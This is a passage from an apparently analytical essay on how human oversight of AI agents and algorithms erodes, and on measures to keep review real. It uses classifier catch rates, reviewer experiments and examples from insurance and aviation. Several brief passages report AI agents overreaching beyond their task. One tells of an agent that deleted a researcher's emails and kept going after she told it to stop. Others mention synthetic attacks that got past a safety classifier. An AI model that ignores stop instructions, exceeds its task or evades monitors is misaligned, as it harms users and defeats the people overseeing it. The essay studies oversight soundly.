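Even if all five premises were true, the outcome might be an improvement. In the erosion argument, each lighter form is a loss, but that is true only if the heavier form was stopping errors. If reviewers were approving nearly everything, replacing them removes an inconvenience and very little protection. Anthropic's classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than its testers did, and the Swedish mammography trial caught at least as many cancers when it assigned second readers by risk.

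Strict approval can also drive people to abandon oversight. According to Anthropic, the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant approval prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing all checks.

To estimate how much this matters, suppose that dangerous commands are equally common in all sessions, that a quarter of sessions have no prompts, and that users have no standing rules. Suppose also that the catch rates are those from Anthropic's experiment, 13.6 percent for the testers and 89 percent for auto mode.

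| Arrangement | Dangerous commands stopped |
|---|---|
| Prompts in three quarters of sessions, answered as the testers answered them | 10% |
| Prompts in three quarters of sessions, answered by perfect reviewers | 75% |
| Auto mode in three quarters of sessions, no check in the rest | 67% |
| Auto mode in every session | 89% |

Even perfect reviewers would stop fewer dangerous commands than auto mode used in every session, because they never see the commands in a quarter of sessions. Real overreach is harder to recognise than the planted commands, but the classifier caught 83 percent of it in Anthropic's small test.

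Developers can also test and improve an automated check more easily than they can retrain thousands of users. In a two-week trial, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of synthetic attacks that had got past the classifier. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version missed, and missed about 2 percent of those that the old version caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent.

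This is a strong case for auto mode over the approval most users were actually giving. The case is weaker for careful reviewers, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The table also shows that much of the benefit depends on whether users who bypass every check choose to switch, which the new default does not force them to do.

The same reasoning could justify every later step. Once people stop reading an exception queue properly, a manager can say that abolishing it would lose nothing. That may be true, but it justifies moving to the next form only if somebody has measured how many errors each form catches. Anthropic measured this for commands, but Meta has published no comparable figures for its product reviews.

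A comparison of catch rates would miss some losses. According to the external review of DeepMind's safety case, as AI systems take over more of the work, people may stop understanding the code or research they are responsible for. They could then fail to recognise that something had gone wrong, even if the model was not pursuing goals of its own. A lighter form of oversight might therefore catch more errors at first but make it harder to return to a heavier one.

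### What brings oversight back

The fifth premise is false if taken literally, because organisations and regulators sometimes restore oversight, often after a failure. The FAA took back final approval of the 737 MAX after two crashes, US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures after the strike on the school in Minab, and Anthropic searched its security tests for intrusions after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem.

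UnitedHealth also gave its frontline clinical reviewers more discretion. STAT (2023) reported that in early November 2023, managers abruptly told them to stop following the rigid rules the company had used to restrict admissions to rehabilitation. The change coincided with scrutiny from Congress and Medicare officials, which followed STAT's earlier articles. Publicity may not have caused the change, and reviewers may not have made better decisions afterward.

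Oversight can also tighten without a disaster. Agarwal and colleagues found that GitHub projects accepted a much smaller share of agent-written changes without human review in early 2026 than in mid-2025. The projects may have adapted to a new kind of contributor. Auto mode also tightens oversight for some people, since it suspends their broadest standing rules and sends the commands they covered to the classifier.

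Regulation can also begin before a scandal peaks. STAT's first article, from March 2023, mentions that Medicare officials had proposed rules the previous December, although the Goldsmith Awards' *Denied by AI* credits STAT's series with prompting federal regulators to issue new rules. Hospitals and doctors had been complaining for some time, and federal inspectors had examined denials from 2019, so the regulators were responding to accumulated evidence rather than to one visible failure.

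The rule requires insurers to judge medical necessity from the individual patient's circumstances, instead of relying on an algorithm that ignores them. As Public Citizen points out, the rule does not prohibit AI tools, and officials may still need to monitor how often insurers deny necessary care. A reviewer could formally comply by opening each patient's file and then always accepting the algorithm's prediction.

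Courts can be slow to restore oversight. Nearly three years after the UnitedHealth suit began, no court had ruled on whether the algorithm replaced doctors. In August 2026 the parties were still disputing whether the company could add a new defence more than a year after the deadline, according to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026).

Restored oversight may not last either. The FAA began returning certification authority to Boeing in 2025. A court restored the speed limit on pork lines in 2021, but regulators proposed abolishing it again in 2026.

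Waiting for a visible failure is also risky. Among the file reports that record when the user noticed the harm, 83 percent involved a user who noticed at once, which should make correction fairly quick. But harm that nobody notices seldom leads to a report, so the true share is probably lower. Among the reports that show whether the user could recover, 40 percent involved a permanent loss. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that many interacting agents can overwhelm oversight faster than people can intervene.

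### How much of the evidence follows one deployment

To test the whole argument, researchers would have to follow one AI system from close review to lighter forms of oversight and measure the catch rate at each stage. No published study appears to do this, and the closest cases each cover only part of the sequence.

| Case | Period | What changed | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | March to October 2026 | Auto mode went from an option to the default | Measured for both forms, but only once |
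| Software company that doubled its output | January 2024 to April 2026 | People reviewed a smaller share of changes and approved more without comment | Unknown |
| naviHealth | 2022 to 2023 | The target for agreement with the algorithm narrowed from 3 to 1 percent | Unknown |
| Boeing aircraft certificates | 2019 to 2025 | The FAA took back final approval, then began to return it | Unknown |

Most of the other evidence consists of snapshots, such as surveys and interviews that record what people say about their habits at one time. The file reports span two years but do not follow particular users. Anthropic's comparison of new and experienced users mainly compares different people, and the growth in standing rules shows a change in settings, not in how many errors are caught.

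*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) reviews the security risks of building software by instructing an AI system in ordinary language. It calls for longer-term studies of how such work affects people's ability to review code. Coding agents would be practical to study first because they already log every prompt, answer and change of settings. Researchers could recruit volunteers when they first install an agent, then show them a harmless imitation of a dangerous command every few months, whichever form of oversight they were using by then.

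## Measures meant to keep review real, and how well they work

Mitchell and colleagues list ways to support people who oversee AI agents, including planted errors, forced pauses, breaks and second checks. They drew most of the ideas from research on older kinds of automation and on AI advice, and did not test them on people overseeing agents. Each measure changes how often errors appear, how much reviewers have to do, how they decide, who does the reviewing, or what the organisation records about them.

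### Planting errors so that they are less rare

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so an organisation can plant extra ones to reduce misses as well as to measure them. Airports do this with threat image projection, software that adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-rays of 1 to 4 percent of passengers' bags. When a screener presses a button to report a threat, the software immediately shows whether the threat was projected. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image.

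The signal detection model used earlier gives a rough estimate of the possible gain from seeding errors. Suppose 10 of a day's 1,000 items are bad, and the organisation adds 30 seeded errors. A reviewer who sets their cut-off to make as few mistakes as possible would then stop about 27 percent of the bad items, compared with 10 percent without seeding, but would wrongly refuse about 5 good items a day instead of one every two days. A reviewer who can recognise the seeds, however, has no reason to become more suspicious of anything else.

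In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed almost 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79 percent of these tests. Those who were better at spotting projected threats also did better in the covert tests. A score on projected threats one standard deviation higher corresponds to finding roughly 85 percent of the real items instead of 79.

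Projected threats therefore measure a real skill, but the study does not show that they improve it, because it had no comparison group without them. Screeners detected more of the projected threats over the years. They may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognise the images, since the airport was required to replace only some of them and reported changing at least 10 percent a year. Buser and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which screeners considered about a third of such images unrealistic.

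The labelling experiment by Epping and colleagues is better evidence that planted cases change behaviour. When more of the cells with known answers were cancerous, participants missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. For people overseeing AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues propose that missing a planted case could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

Seeds also take up attention. Thirty seeds a day take about 14 minutes for a reviewer who spends 29 seconds on each item and two and a half hours for one who spends 5 minutes. Buser and colleagues recommend keeping covert tests as well, because screeners who see threats only as projections may assume that a suspicious bag is safe once the software indicates that it contains no projected threat.

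### Giving each reviewer fewer decisions

A workload cap limits how many items a reviewer receives, so that each item gets enough time. If the remaining items don't wait or go to other reviewers, they go unreviewed, and the organisation has moved to exception-only review or a sampled audit.

Reducing the number of prompts, which should leave more attention for each one, did not noticeably make people stricter in Yan's experiment with a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. A further 44 participants worked with an AI model that allowed 8 of the 18 actions itself and sent them the other 10, including all 7 that went beyond the task. These bad actions made up 70 percent of their prompts, compared with 39 percent for people who were asked about every action. They still blocked only 54 percent of the bad actions, compared with 60 percent in the other group. The difference may be chance,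 and the session may also have been too short for fatigue to matter.

The participants who wrote their own rules chose "ask" for 81 percent of them, which postponed the decision until the agent was already waiting for an answer. Including the time to set the rules, they spent 129 seconds on oversight, which was not reliably less than the 142 seconds spent by people who approved everything.

*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes ConLeash, a tool that limits the damage from careless permissions. Of the 16 people in its user study, 13 said they used "always allow" simply to dismiss prompts. ConLeash restricts each of these permissions to a specific boundary and prompts the user again when the agent goes beyond it. A careless click therefore authorises less, though the tool does not make users read more carefully.

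Another way to reduce prompts is to have people approve a plan instead of each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists the coding agent Devin as an example. But the agent may not follow the plan, and grouping finished steps for review can also hide what it did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports user studies in which people missed errors in long lists of an agent's actions, while summaries of several steps could hide errors. A redesigned display made participants more confident, especially when they were wrong.

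### Showing the reviewer what an action will do

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information helps people who approve an agent's actions. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the underlying invoice data into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the reviewer can recognise the problem only by knowing what went into the file.

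Eighty unpaid volunteers, 20 for each version of the prompt, judged 12 actions each, of which half were unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions stopped | Safe actions refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
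| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

The gap between the two refusal rates, *d − f*, grew from 37 to 62 percentage points, so reviewers became better at telling unsafe actions from safe ones. Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further gain from arranging it around the consequence could be due to chance. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, reviewers stopped the same number of violations with either arrangement.

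Participants took twice as long with the better prompts and found them more demanding. At 33 seconds each, 1,000 items would take over nine hours, so the lone reviewer in the earlier example could not finish them in a day. Participants also saw only accurate statements of the consequences. In a separate test, the software that would have to produce these statements detected 89 percent of violations, so it would sometimes falsely reassure a reviewer who trusted it.

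Evidence can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 46 physicians answered questions first on their own and then with an AI system. Their accuracy rose from 71 to 83 percent. But they resisted only 35 percent of the AI system's wrong answers when they thought a source supported the answer, compared with 92 percent when they thought none did. Physicians who already believed an answer may have judged its sources more generously, so the sources may not account for the whole difference.

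### Making people think before they agree

Cognitive forcing means designing a decision so that people have to think before they can accept a suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an experiment in which 199 people looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI system suggested the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide before seeing them, wait 30 seconds, or click to request them.

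| When the AI system was wrong | Followed its suggestion | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% |
| No AI system | – | 49% |

Seeing a wrong suggestion lowered people's accuracy by 41 percentage points, and forcing recovered 19 of those points. But forcing barely changed accuracy across all the questions, presumably because people also rejected more of the correct suggestions. Deciding first, waiting and clicking did not differ significantly in the experiment.

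Forcing takes time and reduces goodwill. A 30-second wait for each of 1,000 items adds up to 500 minutes, which is longer than the reviewer's working day. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, though they did not like them significantly less. In general, people who trusted the system more and wanted to use it again did worse when it was wrong, so an organisation that chooses a design by user ratings may end up with one that leads to more mistakes. Forcing also seemed to help mainly people who enjoy mental effort.

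Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested forcing on AI-written plans, which is closer to overseeing an agent. Its 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained one planted error each. Before giving a verdict, one group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third had to do both, and a control group did neither.

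People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than those who considered changes to a step. The abstract describes looking for assumptions as the most effective way to reduce over-reliance, but the difference from the control group was not significant. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, this group had lower odds of a correct verdict than the control group. The experiment therefore gives little reason to add such questions to approval prompts. Participants rated the combination of both exercises as most helpful, although it did not reliably improve their verdicts.

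Requiring written reasons is a related measure, and its effect depends on which decisions need them. Polish job counsellors and Utah judges had to give reasons only when they refused, which made approval the easier choice. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking reviewers what assumption an approval rests on, which would make approving take some effort too. But Ghosh and colleagues' results are a reason to test this before relying on it, and reviewers could learn to paste in the same sentence every time.

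### Changing who reviews

Rotation limits how long anyone has to stay alert. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners usually changed position about every 20 minutes. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre for aviation security, cites a study in which screeners' detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. Twenty minutes may therefore be too long at busy times. The finding supports the reasoning behind rotation but does not measure how much rotation helps. Rotation could do harm if a new reviewer takes over halfway through an agent's task without knowing what the user asked for.

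A second reader can stop items that the first one missed. If each reader catches a share *d* of the bad items, their misses are independent, and either can stop an item, together they catch

1 − (1 − *d*)²

Two of Anthropic's testers would stop about 25 percent of the dangerous commands, compared with 13.6 percent for one, but they would also refuse more harmless commands and take twice as much paid time. In Lijo's model of checking time, adding a second reader has exactly the same effect as doubling the first reader's time. A second person therefore helps more than extra minutes only if they notice different things or bring fresh attention. They may help less if each reader relaxes because the other will also check. The rule for combining their decisions also matters, since majority votes made rare errors harder to catch in the labelling study.

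Mitchell and colleagues propose that people who benefit from an approval should not give it. Meta's product teams show why this might matter, since the company judges them partly on how fast they launch. A programmer who supervises their own coding agent cannot easily be independent because they want the task finished, but their company could give someone else the final say over changes to live systems.

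### Tracking the reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviewers who spend less time on each item while approving just as many, or who disagree with the agent less often as they get tired. One of their new proposals is to track whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes rise.

Like an approval rate, these signs are ambiguous, because the work may have become easier or the agent may have improved. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. A tool that stopped asking after a run of approvals could grant lasting permission because a reviewer was tired one afternoon.

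The catch rate on seeded errors is more informative, but measuring it for one person takes many seeds. Buser and colleagues calculated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners. A reliability of 0.7, enough for a rough first indication, took an average of 125 projected threats per screener. If a low score has consequences, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 214. A reviewer who received one seed each working day would need about ten months to reach 214. The airport's scores also left out false alarms, so a screener who reported every bag would have had a perfect score.

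Tracking is a form of workplace surveillance, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that managers could use the data for other purposes, such as performance evaluations. Reviewers can also game it. If a manager checks the time per item, a reviewer can leave each one open while doing something else. Pooling results across a team would reduce the pressure on individuals and give a usable catch rate sooner, though it would not show which reviewers need help.

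### Taking people out of routine decisions

Since these measures take time and often let many errors through, an organisation might do better without human approval of routine items. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers would have added almost nothing to what auto mode's classifier caught. Evidence from medicine also gives this some support. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. But doctors using the AI system did not clearly do better than the system alone.

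Adding a person can make decisions worse. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an experiment in which 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, predicted how American pupils had ranked in a mathematics test. They could choose a recommendation from an algorithm or another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while the other could adjust it.

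People chose the algorithm 66 percent of the time when they could not adjust its answer, and 7 percentage points more often when they could. The average error was slightly higher with adjustments (18.0 percentiles) than without them (17.4). People changed 63 percent of the recommendations, so their approval was not simply automatic, but they did not know where changes would help. They adjusted 60 percent of the least accurate quarter of recommendations and 64 percent of the others. Being able to adjust the answer still made them more confident in it.

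The loss of accuracy was small, and the task gave people little chance to do better. They had no special knowledge of American pupils, saw the same information as the algorithm and received no feedback. Large errors usually occurred when a pupil had done unusually well or badly for their profile, which was hard to predict from the profile itself. A doctor who can examine the patient, or a programmer who knows that a database is in use, may have information that the AI system lacks. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence against human review in general than against adding a reviewer who knows no more than the system.

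The increase in uptake supports one of Green's main concerns, that the promise of human oversight makes people accept algorithms without making the algorithms better. Most participants still wanted a human to monitor important automated decisions. On a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always), their average answer was 75.

### Evidence before use

Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm and its oversight with evidence, and win public approval, before using it. This moves the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution. An agency could not use an algorithm that violated fundamental rights, was badly suited to the decision or could not be trusted, even with a human reviewer. It would also have to show that the algorithm improves human decisions. Green does not conclude that governments should never use algorithms, or that they should let them decide alone.

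This would put the burden of proof on the agency instead of the people the algorithm affects. An agency planning to rely on caseworkers, for example, would have to produce evidence that they can recognise the algorithm's mistakes before anyone wrongly loses a benefit. The proposal is for governments. A company choosing a coding agent has no comparable public process, but it could apply the same test internally.

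Evidence from before adoption can become outdated, however, so an agency would need to repeat the test after major changes, such as a new model. The test also has to resemble the actual job. A trial like Hossain and colleagues', in which half the actions are unsafe, would probably overstate how often reviewers catch unsafe actions when only one in a thousand is unsafe.

### What a person provides besides catching errors

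A human reviewer who catches few errors may still be worth having. Green points out that an algorithm follows predetermined rules and cannot adapt them to an unusual case, while people expect public decisions to consider their circumstances. Automated decisions also threaten due process when people receive no notice or cannot inspect and challenge them. A person with the power to hear an objection and reverse the decision can provide a remedy that a more accurate system would not.

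Instead of approving every item, a reviewer can concentrate on appeals, where the affected person may supply facts missing from the original record. But appeals help only those who know about the decision and can contest it. In Medicare Advantage, for example, most denials went unchallenged. An organisation that replaces approval with appeals therefore also needs audits to find mistakes that nobody contests.

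Putting a name beside each approval is not enough for accountability and, as Green warns, may only shift blame onto low-level staff. An executive who chose the system, can withdraw it and set the workload is better placed to answer for its failures than a clerk who had 29 seconds to read each case.

Somebody must also be able to stop the system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes designs in which an agent pauses before a consequential action and resumes only after a person has made an explicit, recorded decision. Instructing an agent to pause or stop does not guarantee that it will. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages from her inbox and continued when she told it to stop.

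*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a formal approval step may only record a click that cannot change the action that follows. An organisation can check for this by tracing an action from the approval screen to its final effect and confirming that a refusal prevents it. The author's own approval queue failed this kind of audit.
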